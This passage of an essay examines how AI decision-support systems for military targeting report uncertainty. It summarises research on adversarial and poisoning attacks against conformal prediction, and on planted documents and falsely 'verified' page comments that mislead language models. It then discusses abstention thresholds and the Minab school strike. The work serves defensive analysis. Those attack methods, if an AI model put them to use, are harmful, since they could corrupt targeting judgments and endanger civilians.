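*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains why this works. If the new building is the same sort of case as the other 99, the error score of its true label is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the combined list. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in position 90 or lower, which keeps the true label in the set. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds an upper limit. With 99 examples and no two scores equal, the true label is in the set between 90% and 91% of the time.

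According to *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), the guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is. A poor model produces larger prediction sets.

The 90% is an average over all buildings. In a town with 20 stores and 80 other buildings, the software could reach 90% by including the true label for all 80 others but only ten of the stores. Engineers could run the procedure separately for stores if they had enough confirmed stores.

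The more serious condition is that the new building must resemble the old ones. This is called exchangeability, and it means that shuffling all 100 buildings wouldn't change the odds of anything. A store that the group has disguised since the engineers collected their examples doesn't meet this condition. Gendler and others showed in 2022 that small deliberate changes to the inputs can break the guarantee, according to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

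If the group can tamper with 15 buildings in every 100, and every attempt removes the true label from a set that would have contained it, the share of sets containing the true label falls from 90% to 75%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a general limit of this kind, where the possible loss depends on how much the new cases differ from the old. If the group tampers only with its own buildings, all 15 losses fall among the town's 20 stores, so the sets miss the true label for most of the stores.

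### Leaving room for an attacker

Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee against attacks of limited size. Engineers work out the most an attacker could change any score and add that amount to the threshold. If that amount is 0.15, the threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and the software keeps any label with a probability of at least 0.05. It now keeps all three labels for the building by the market.

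Suppose this building really is a clinic, and the model would have given "clinic" 0.27 on an untouched picture. Someone who wants the army to bomb it sends in an altered picture, which lowers the 0.27 to 0.12. For the altered picture, the ordinary set contains only "store", while the robust set still includes "clinic". *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) explains that any label the ordinary method would have kept on the untouched picture stays in the robust set for the altered one, so the 90% guarantee also applies to altered pictures.

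The hard part is proving that an attacker can't move a score by more than 0.15. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses models whose output can change only at a limited rate as the picture changes. If a score can move by at most 3 for each unit of change in the picture, and the attacker can change the picture by at most 0.05 units, the score can't move by more than 0.15. Other methods add random noise to the picture, which blurs the effect of small changes. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* needs only one noisy copy of each picture, but warns that an adversary can break the guarantee if the noise is fixed instead of newly drawn each time.

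This protection makes the sets larger. "Store, clinic or empty" is certain to be right but doesn't help the officer. If an attacker could move scores by 0.20, the threshold would reach 1, and every set would contain every label. Researchers have found ways to make robust sets much smaller, but *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that aims to make the sets as large as possible. Such an attack can give the group the delay it wanted even when every set contains the true label.

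Some attacks fall outside the assumed limit. Researchers often measure a change to a picture by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An ambulance that covers 400 pixels and brightens each by 0.5 changes the picture by √(400 × 0.25) = 10 units, or 200 times the limit of 0.05. To allow for a change that large, the software would have to keep every label for every building. A forged entry in the health register doesn't change the picture, so a limit on changes to the picture doesn't cover it.

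The guarantee also depends on the 99 confirmed examples, which an opponent can corrupt. Suppose a clerk working for the group gives ten of them wrong labels to which the model assigns almost no probability. The error scores in positions 90 to 99 are then close to 1, so the threshold is too, and nearly every label stays in every set. The clerk could instead replace the ten hardest examples with ten easy ones. The threshold would then drop to the score that was in position 80, and the sets would contain the true label 80% of the time while the software reported 90%.

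A model's confidence can be partly protected against manipulation. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Scholten and Günnemann (2025) combine models trained on separate parts of the data, which gives a provable guarantee against both altered inputs and poisoned training data. As with the voting classifiers that limit the effect of poisoned pictures, the guarantee holds only up to the amount of tampering the engineers planned for.

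### Stated confidence when the sources are false

A language model can state its confidence as a number or in words. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* stresses that this statement is itself generated text, which reflects how people express confidence rather than how often the model is right.

Web search can make a model's stated confidence less reliable even when nobody has manipulated the results. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four models on 783 factual questions with and without search. With search, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, but its calibration error also rose, from 10 to 17 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 73% to 87%, and its calibration error from 8 to 21 points. Kale blames overconfidence, but if GPT-5 was right on 91% of the questions, overconfidence can account for at most 9 of its 17 points. The rest would have to come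 from correct answers given with too little confidence.

False sources do much more damage. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six models 920 yes-or-no health questions, along with a web page that supported the right answer, one that contradicted it, or both. They took confidence from the models' scores for "yes" and "no", using softmax. These are the averages:

| Pages supplied | Accuracy | Calibration error |
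|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 15.1 points |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 5.7 points |
| False page | 42.5% | 45.6 points |
| Correct page, then false page | 82.5% | 8.4 points |
| False page, then correct page | 71.4% | 16.8 points |

Swapping the order of the same two pages changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. Confidence also didn't reliably fall when the pages disagreed. Four of the six models became more certain when the correct page came before the false one.

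When the models had only the false page, the average ranking score was 0.48, and the most confident quarter of the answers was about two points less accurate than the full set. Han and colleagues then trained a detector to predict which confident answers were wrong. Combining it with the models' confidence raised accuracy on the most trusted quarter by 33 points over confidence alone. But they had trained the detector on questions that all came with a false page. A version trained on other combinations of pages did no better than chance, and an army wouldn't know in advance which combination it had.

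*NOVA* (2026) trains models to fall back on what they learned in training when the passages they retrieve contradict each other. *NOVA* accepts that this sometimes means ignoring the correct passage. That trade-off is reasonable for medical questions, but a model has probably learned nothing in training about the clinic by the market, so its confidence after falling back should be very low.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built an invented internet of 15,476 articles, with several independent articles supporting each true claim, and let models search it. When they put one false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65% to 18%. It hardly searched any more than before, averaging 6.6 tool uses instead of 6.5, and its stated confidence remained high. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%, although that was a small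 sample. All the models in the test are now old, but the result fits the earlier finding that models can be poor at judging whether sources are independent.

Planted documents can make a model more confident in a false answer. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced two of the five documents given to Llama 3.1, an older model with 8 billion weights, with planted ones. The model then gave its own words a higher probability, and ten answers to the same question resembled each other more closely, so asking again would have made the false answer look more reliable. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) also found higher confidence in wrong answers under misleading documents, both in Llama 3.1 and in the larger GPT-4o.

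Ren and colleagues did find a different warning sign inside the model. Language models give each part of their input a weight, called attention, which was more concentrated on single documents when some of the documents were planted. A detector that used this pattern separated poisoned cases from clean ones with a ranking score between 0.83 and 0.93. They built the planted documents with one known method, so the detector still needs testing against an attacker who knows how the detector works. It might also raise false alarms about the town, where an honest collection may hold only one useful document on a building.

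The tone of an answer is no better a guide. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) planted false passages among documents on British building rules. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers in strongly assertive language fell by only 4.3 points.

Newer models can also be misled if they answer without working through the evidence. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four fast decision models, which return a choice and a probability in a fraction of a second without writing out their reasoning. Each of the 1,440 tasks was a web page with some figures and a simple question about them, such as whether A is greater than B when A is 2 and B is 3. The researchers then added a comment to the page that either gave a false answer and called it verified,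 or gave the figures a false meaning, for example that A stands for −2 and B for −3.

On clean pages, the models were right 91% of the time, with an average calibration error of 2.6 points. Adding a comment that gave either a false answer or a false meaning raised that error to about 36 points. When the comment gave a false answer, one model, Jev 1.13, fell from 95% accuracy to 37%, while its average confidence only fell from 93% to 83%. False answers misled the models more on hard sums, while false meanings misled them more on easy ones, because the models did the arithmetic correctly with the wrong numbers.

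Raising the confidence threshold didn't reliably remove the errors. When the false-answer comment turned Jev 1.13's right answers wrong, three-quarters of the wrong answers still had a confidence of at least 80%. Telling the models to weigh outside comments cautiously made false answers less effective but false meanings more effective in three of the four models. Telling Jev 1.13 to ignore outside comments cut the success rate of attacks from 62% to 10%, but an army can't tell its software to ignore informants and registers.

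A little reasoning helped far more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and its fast version, Luna Decisions, use the same underlying model. With the cautious instruction, the fast version was right on 39% of the pages with a false comment. The ordinary version, which wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average, was right on 96% and took 1.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The comparison covered only 48 tasks, each with two false comments, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

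Even so, every page in that test also contained the true figures, and the model only had to use them. For the officer's question about the clinic, there may be no accurate record to check against, and the model can't produce one by reasoning longer about a forged register entry.

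## What should the system report, and when should it decline to answer?

US intelligence agencies have long dealt with doubtful evidence, and since 2007 they have had written rules for reporting it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the current directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to express likelihood in fixed terms that stand for ranges. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts must also explain how well supported each judgment is, often by stating high, moderate or low confidence. They may not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

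This separation would help the army tell apart the two buildings that both scored 67%, because it has evidence about only one of them.

ODNI also wants analysts to describe possible deception, the age of their information, and each source's access and motives. Analysts should explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions and name observations that would change it. These rules are for people who write intelligence reports. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't cover decision support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out.

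### What "confidence" means

Intelligence analysts still struggle with the rules for reporting confidence. According to a National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released in 2024, official guidance has never clearly defined confidence levels, agencies use different criteria, and most reports seem to default to "moderate". As an example of a nonsensical report, the paper describes one stating that a country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but that the analysts have low confidence in this.

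In 2007 Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told President George W. Bush that analysts were virtually certain that a site at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme. But they had found no other part of the programme, so Hayden could offer the judgment only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required evidence of an imminent threat. Israel bombed the site later that year.

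In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser use this case to argue that "confidence" mixes up three things: reliability (how much a judgment rests on evidence about the case instead of prior assumptions), how widely reasonable people could disagree, and responsiveness (how far new information could move the estimate). Hayden's report was weak on reliability, although the analysts agreed with each other.

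In 2016, researchers surveyed 223 officials at the US National War College. In one invented case, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at 60% or 75%, and the researchers independently varied three kinds of confidence. Each affected how the officials judged the proposed action. The survey can't show how officials would behave during a real crisis, but it suggests that they can use more information than a single vague label provides.

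A decision support system that printed "moderate confidence" beside a score would repeat this confusion. It could instead print the facts a person needs to judge reliability and responsiveness.

### A report on the weapons store

Suppose the building by the market shows all three indicators: vans at night, an intercepted call and an informant's report. The army will consider a strike only if the probability that the building stores rockets is above 95%. A useful report might look like this:

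| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Probability of a rocket store if nobody staged the evidence | 99% |
| Probability if one officer in the group stages all three indicators at 30% of the other buildings | 30% |
| Staging that would change the advice | One building in the whole town |
| Record that matters most | Informant's report, nine days old; nobody has asked how the informant saw the basement |
| Cheapest observation that could settle it | Follow one of the vans for a night |
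| Other uses | Clinic on the ground floor, confirmed by phone two days ago; about 60 people by day, four at night |

The staging figure is the most useful because the officer only has to judge whether the group might have staged even one building. Only about ten real stores show all three indicators, so a single staged building lowers the probability to about 90%, below the army's threshold.

The informant's report matters most because the group may be unable to arrange it. If it can't, the group has to stage the vans and the call at five buildings before the probability falls below 95%. Without the informant, the vans and the call would give only 94% even if neither was staged.

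Following a van is a good test because the other side can easily send an empty van to a school, but sending it on to a real launcher would show the army where the launcher is. Suppose vans go on to a launcher from 90% of real stores and from 1% of staged ones. If the army now thinks the building has a 46% chance of being a store, one night's flight will raise that to 99% if the van goes on to a launcher, or lower it to 8% if it doesn't.

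### A score, a range or a set of labels

The 46% comes from combining the 99% and the 30%, and it shows why a range can mislead. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014) that a range always implies a single number for anyone choosing what to do now. If an estimate is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, the person should act as if it were 60%. Acting on anything lower gives the 40% more weight than it deserves.

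Friedman and Zeckhauser use the search for Osama bin Laden as an example. In 2011, President Obama's advisers put the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anywhere from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama complained that this offered more confusion, not more certainty, and settled on about 50/50. Averaging estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% gives 69%. The lowest estimate came from a team whose job was to doubt the evidence, so they think it deserved less weight.

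Their argument is sound, but finding the right number is harder when someone may have staged the evidence. Suppose that, before looking at the building, the army thinks two cases are equally likely. In the first, the group stages nothing, and in the second, it stages all three indicators at 30% of the other buildings. The two cases give probabilities of 99% and 30%, and the correct combined probability is 46% rather than the midpoint of about 65%. A building picked at random shows all three indicators about 10% of the time if nobody is staging them and 34% of the time if somebody is. Seeing all three is therefore evidence of staging, so the lower probability should get more weight.

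Averaging also fails when the estimates rest on different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Someone who knew both facts would probably go above 40%. But if the country had staged both to frighten its neighbour, that person might do better to go below 30%.

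A range helps the officer decide whether to wait. "46% now, and 99% or 8% after one night" gives much more information than "between 30% and 99%", which would be the same even if no further observation could narrow it.

Describing a probability in words is worse than either. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a planned invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%. According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, they reported to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. The report's author had meant "not too good".

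The US Defense Intelligence Agency once tried a format close to the one suggested here. In January 1976, after the White House and others had complained about the quality of intelligence, it began putting percentages in two of its main products, according to an article published by the CIA. The agency also added letters to show how far analysts trusted their sources, but later dropped the experiment, according to the National Intelligence University.

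The system can use a set of labels, such as one produced by conformal prediction, to decide when to stop and ask a human. *No Need for Learning to Defer? (2025)* describes a rule in which the system accepts the label if the set contains only one, and otherwise passes the case to a human expert, chosen by which mistakes each expert tends to make.

An opponent can exploit this rule by enlarging the prediction sets or by shrinking them to a wrong label. The attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* enlarges the sets and doesn't require knowing the defender's threshold. Shrinking them is more dangerous, because software that follows the rule would then act on the wrong label without asking anybody. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction (2026)* put four language models under social pressure, such as an appeal to authority, to change their answers to multiple-choice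 questions. In 12% of the cases where this turned their combined answer from right to wrong, the set also shrank to just the wrong label.

The figure reached 29% for single models. Google's Gemma was the safest, with a figure close to zero, mainly because its sets averaged 3.0 of the four options. Those large sets also made it one of the least helpful models.

Label sets also leave out information that the officer needs. "Store or clinic" could mean probabilities of 50/50 or 75/25, and a reader could easily miss that the building may be both. Label sets are better suited to routing pictures to analysts than to briefing an officer about a strike.

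### Deception as one of the hypotheses

Intelligence agencies also teach a method for weighing explanations against each other, called analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which hypothesis, and picks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. An analyst who suspects deception can give it a column of its own:

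| Evidence | Weapons store | Ordinary building | Building staged to look like a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vans at night | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Intercepted call | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Informant's report | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Van goes on to a launcher | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

Without the last row, the store and the staged building are tied. The tie is useful if it leads the analyst to look for a row that would break it. But the method doesn't account for how common staging is. The table would be the same whether the group had staged one building or 24, although the probability of a store would be 90% with one and 30% with 24.

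The evidence that the analysis of competing hypotheses improves judgment is weak. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn the method in half a day or to get no training until afterwards. The analysts then had to identify which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 facts about him, a table of how common each was in each tribe, and the tribes' shares of the population. The correct tribe had a probability of 46%.

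Thirty-six percent of the trained analysts chose the correct tribe, compared with 33% of the others. Only three of the 25 trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. More than a third of the trained analysts reached a conclusion that didn't match their own tables, but none of the untrained analysts whose work the researchers could check did so. Most of the trained analysts ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. Dhami and colleagues also review a few smaller experiments, which found mixed or no benefits.

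Groups of 25 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit. One result does favour the method. Of the trained analysts, 60% checked whether their conclusion would hold under different assumptions, compared with 4% of the others. An army needs this habit when it has to guess how much the group stages.

The experiment couldn't test the method against deception, because the analysts learned that the man had taken a truth serum and that all his information was accurate. The researchers see no reason why the method would do better on messier problems, and they suggest Bayesian reasoning with software instead. A decision support system can easily do the calculations the analysts got wrong, provided someone has listed staging as a possibility and given it a probability.

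### How sure is sure enough?

The 95% threshold comes from comparing two mistakes. A wrong strike hits a building that isn't a weapons store, and a missed target is a store that the army leaves alone. If p is the probability of a store, striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(wrong strike), and leaving the building alone has an expected cost of p × C(missed target). Striking costs less only if

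p > C(wrong strike) / (C(wrong strike) + C(missed target))

If a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold for striking is a probability of 20/21, or about 95%, that the target is valid. The naive estimate of 99% is above that threshold, but the corrected estimate of 30% is well below it.

The ratio of 20 is a moral and political judgment that nobody can measure, and people with authority over the strike should make it before the software uses it. The ratio should also vary by building and hour. If 20 is right for a clinic with four people inside at night, and the harm grows in proportion to the number of people, the ratio is 300 at noon, when 60 people are inside. That raises the threshold to 99.7%, which even the naive figure doesn't reach.

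Passing the threshold doesn't make a strike lawful, because the formula covers only the risk of being wrong about the building and leaves out the proportionality judgment.

An army can usually do something other than strike or walk away. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, adds the option of declining to decide, at a cost c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification (2020)* covers the case where both kinds of error cost 1. If c is 0.2, the classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and decline in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% therefore lead to the same decision.

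*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem (2013)* gives formulas for errors that differ in severity. Suppose a missed target has a loss of 1, a wrong strike has a loss of 20, and declining has a loss of 0.4, which covers the drone's time, the delay and the chance that the second look is also wrong. The army should then strike only if the probability that the building is a target is above 98%, leave it alone below 40%, and look again in between. For the same building, the rule recommends a strike at 99%, the estimate with no allowance for staging, another look at 46%, and leaving it alone at 30%.

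Chow's rule therefore gives no protection against deliberate ambiguity if the probability it uses doesn't account for that ambiguity. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown (2018)* notes that the rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice.

Classifiers generally decline when a case is ambiguous or very different from the training data, according to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025). A building with all three indicators fits neither description, even if the group staged them. A system that faces an opponent should also decline when one person could have arranged all the evidence for its answer with little effort.

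*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain (2026)* finds that training language models to abstain mostly makes them better at answering and does little to improve their choice of when to abstain. That favours a separate rule outside the model, where engineers can include the staging calculation and a lawyer can read the rule.

Detecting tampered inputs and declining to judge them is about as hard as classifying them correctly. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries (2026)* cites a proof that anyone who could reliably reject inputs altered by up to a certain amount could also build a classifier that withstands alterations half as large.

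### An opponent who wants delay

The rules so far assume that only the army is worse off when the system declines to answer. But the armed group may want the system to decline, because rockets in a building survive while the army can't decide whether to strike it.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) shows how abstention can help against applicants who fake their scores. In its model, scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and only applicants above 0 should be accepted. Suppose faking gets harder the further an applicant moves a score, and moving it by more than 1 is never worthwhile. If the classifier accepts everyone above 0, the quarter of applicants who score between −1 and 0 fake their way in.

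Suppose the classifier instead declines to decide on any score between −1 and 1. Undeserving applicants can no longer reach a "yes", so they don't fake their scores. Deserving applicants between 0 and 1 raise their scores to 1, which does no harm. The classifier declines only the quarter of applicants who score between −1 and 0. If declining counts as 0.3 of an error, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075 per applicant.

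Declining to act on ambiguous scores should work against a neighbour who stages evidence to get the army to bomb the clinic, because the neighbour gains nothing if the army hesitates. But it helps an armed group that is hiding rockets. Suppose the group's stores have scores spread evenly from 0 to 2, and the group can lower any score by up to 1. If the army strikes every building above 0, the group can save half its stores. If the army declines to act on scores between −1 and 1, half the stores are already safe, and the group can save the rest by lowering their scores to 1.

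Alkarmi and colleagues prove that the best abstention rule never increases the decider's loss, because the decider could always choose never to abstain. The proof holds whatever the opponent wants, but it is of little use to an army, because never abstaining would mean striking every building that scores even slightly above 0, which is unlawful. They also find that abstention can increase faking by undeserving applicants when faking is easy, as it is when it only takes parking an ambulance.

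When the system declines to answer, the army can look for more evidence, so the system should name the next observation, who could make it and by when. The search takes drones and analysts from other work, and the group has the advantage because it can make a building ambiguous in an hour, while the army needs a night to check it. Friedman and Zeckhauser's idea of responsiveness gives a rule for when to stop searching. Once no observation the army has the resources to make would move the probability across a threshold, further waiting only helps the group.

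If checks are random, the group can't be sure its stores are safe in ambiguous buildings. Suppose the town has 40 ambiguous buildings and the army can check eight a night. If the software always sends drones to the eight most suspicious ones, the group only has to keep its real stores out of the top eight. If the army picks eight at random each night, any particular store has a 79% chance of being checked at least once within a week. The drawback is that many flights go to buildings that are probably harmless. Only the checks should be random, since no commander could justify randomly choosing a target to attack.

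Ranking cases by stakes puts the checks where a mistake would be worst, such as a possible store of long-range rockets beside a school. But the group can then make an empty building look important, or keep its rockets in one that looks unimportant. Choosing some of the checks at random limits both tricks. If the army uses six checks each day for the highest stakes and picks two of the other 34 buildings at random, a rocket store in one of those 34 has about a 35% chance of being checked within a week.

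Some systems cap the share of cases they may refer to people, so that analysts can keep up. An opponent can exploit the cap by flooding the system with ambiguous cases. If analysts can handle 40 cases a day and the opponent creates 100 ambiguous ones, the software has to guess at 60. The system should not recommend a strike in any case beyond the cap, however long the queue is.

That follows from the legal default, under which the army must treat a building as protected while it remains in doubt. The group will exploit this, and some of its rockets will survive as a result. Weighing the expected harms still favours the default in the weapons-store case. Among ten buildings that each have a 30% chance of being a store, the army would expect three that are stores and seven that are not. If missing a store counts as 1 unit of harm and wrongly striking a building counts as 20, leaving all ten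 alone does 3 units of expected harm, while striking all ten does 7 × 20 = 140. Even if the group's delaying tactics made each missed store ten times as harmful, leaving the buildings alone would do 30.

So the group's gain from delay is a reason to make checks faster and cheaper, and only rarely a reason to strike. But the sum treats each store separately. If hiding lets the group keep every store in the town, it may win a battle that it would lose with half of them, and the harm could be much greater than the sum of the misses.

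### Acting under doubt

Sometimes waiting is risky enough to justify acting on weak evidence. When Obama received the first reports in autumn 2010 that Osama bin Laden might be living in Abbottabad, he asked for more information. By the next spring, officials had run out of ways to get it and still had no proof. Each further week made it more likely that the occupants would notice the surveillance or leave. Obama ordered the raid although he put the chance that bin Laden was there at about 50%.

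The evidence at al-Kibar was stronger than at Abbottabad, and the analysts agreed more. But they thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so waiting carried little risk. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that the chance of learning more helped to decide both cases. A system that reported only probabilities would have made it look as if Bush, who held back, had a stronger case for attacking than Obama, who ordered the raid.

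Choosing a raid instead of a bomb probably mattered too. Soldiers who enter a house can see who is there before they shoot, so a mistake is less likely to kill a family. If raiding the wrong house were only as bad as missing the target, the threshold would fall to 50%. But the harm of raiding the wrong house includes the danger to the soldiers, and an army fighting for a town often can't reach the building on foot.

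Missed targets can also be much worse than the ratio of 20 to 1 implies. If rockets from the store are about to kill soldiers or civilians in the next town, a missed target might be ten times as bad as that ratio assumes, so a wrong strike would be only twice as bad as a miss. The threshold falls to 67%. If the group had staged each indicator separately, a building that showed all three would have a 72% chance of being a store, and the army would have a reasonable case for striking it, but it still wouldn't at 46% or 30%.

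People who advise governments can be too cautious as well as too certain. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) describes a dispute between scholars who think national security officials are overconfident and others who think their professional culture discourages them from taking risks with their judgments. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A decision support system that declines to recommend a strike should still give its probabilities, because without them the officer has to guess.

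Urgency can increase the harm from a wrong strike as well as from a missed target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a case in which a target is preparing to move and the only weapon within reach has a larger blast than the planners wanted. The commander has to weigh the target's escape against the extra danger to people nearby. A system that raised only its estimate of the harm from an escape would push towards a strike.

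An opponent can also fake urgency. Someone who wants the army to bomb the clinic could have the informant add that the rockets will leave tonight. In the example with a ratio of 20 to 1, this claim alone could raise the cost of a second look from 0.4 to more than 0.95, and Chow's rule would then never recommend one. The army should ask who could have planted the deadline, as it does with the vans, and check whether anything besides the informant's word supports it.

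## Do people act on the warnings a system gives?

People may go ahead even when a system clearly flags its information as doubtful. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a missile destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A preliminary US inquiry found that the missile was American and that the target record was out of date. CNN's sources say that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old records in the military's databases. There is no sign that anyone forged or planted anything.

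### The school and its record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in a building that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers disappeared, the building gained three public entrances, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, summarised CNN's reporting that images from December 2025 showed what looked like a crowd playing in the yard.

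Iran wasn't hiding the school. Stewart and Ali (2026) mention archived copies of its website in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

The Americans meant to hit the base next door. Officers at US Central Command worked out the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that still labelled the school building as a military target. At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter that summarises press reports, this was in 2019. Others reviewed the site several times in later years but did not update that database.

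The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the database as a 1980s product that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it.

Both the old database and MARS carried notices that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use, according to Xinhua. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the software for developing targets. In Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two of CNN's sources say that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

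With little time, analysts first updated the targets that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority records unchanged, some of them ten years old. Checking launchers first made some sense because they move, but buildings also change, though more slowly.

The story of the bypassed warnings comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies. An intelligence analyst, for example, has a reason to say that the commanders knew. A US official gave CNN a broader account of failures going back years, with possible missteps at several layers. Both accounts could be true, since a record can go uncorrected for years and a commander can then ignore a warning about it.

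### The strike and the dead

The 28th was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, school staff phoned parents to come and collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and went to the supermarket. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions, which hit at least five buildings in the compound.

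The published death counts differ:

| Who counted | Dead |
|---|---|
| Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, from names | 157 identified (123 children and 34 adults), and at most 168 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Associated Press | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as reported by CNN | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Iranian officials, as reported by The New York Times | At least 175, most of them children |
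| The 25 senators, from press reports | At least 175, about 120 of them children |

The figure of 168 seems to have first meant all the dead and later, as people repeated it, only the children. Airwars' list fits the first meaning better. If 168 children had died, the group would have missed 45 of them after months of searching. That isn't impossible, because Iran shut down the internet and families feared punishment for talking to foreigners. Even by the lowest count, the strike was probably the American mistake that killed the most civilians since the bombing of the Amiriyah shelter.

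*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported in March that the United States had opened a formal investigation. The investigating officer submitted a first version of the investigation in April. *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in May that the head of Central Command said the work was "coming to an end". In September the Afghan news agency Khaama Press (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the inquiry had found several failures, including old data that still classed the school as a Guard site.

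According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg then reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff not to expect the report to be published before the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had not confirmed the delay, according to *Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay* (2026). A month after the election, there is still no public sign of the report.

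President Trump has said he doesn't think the missile was American, and he suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". People who know that pictures can be faked can use that knowledge to dismiss real ones.

### The embassy in Belgrade

American forces had made a similar mistake in May 1999, during the Kosovo war, when they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had told the military that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. According to The New York Times, the CIA had relied on outdated maps and careless methods, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

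The embassy had moved to its new building in 1996, but the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not show the new address. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered as the workforce was "spread thin". He also described an intelligence officer who had doubted the location and raised the matter by phone before the strike, which went ahead anyway. Someone inside the system had noticed a problem in both Belgrade and Minab, and in Minab the software had also detected one, if CNN's sources are right.

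### Did AI choose the school?

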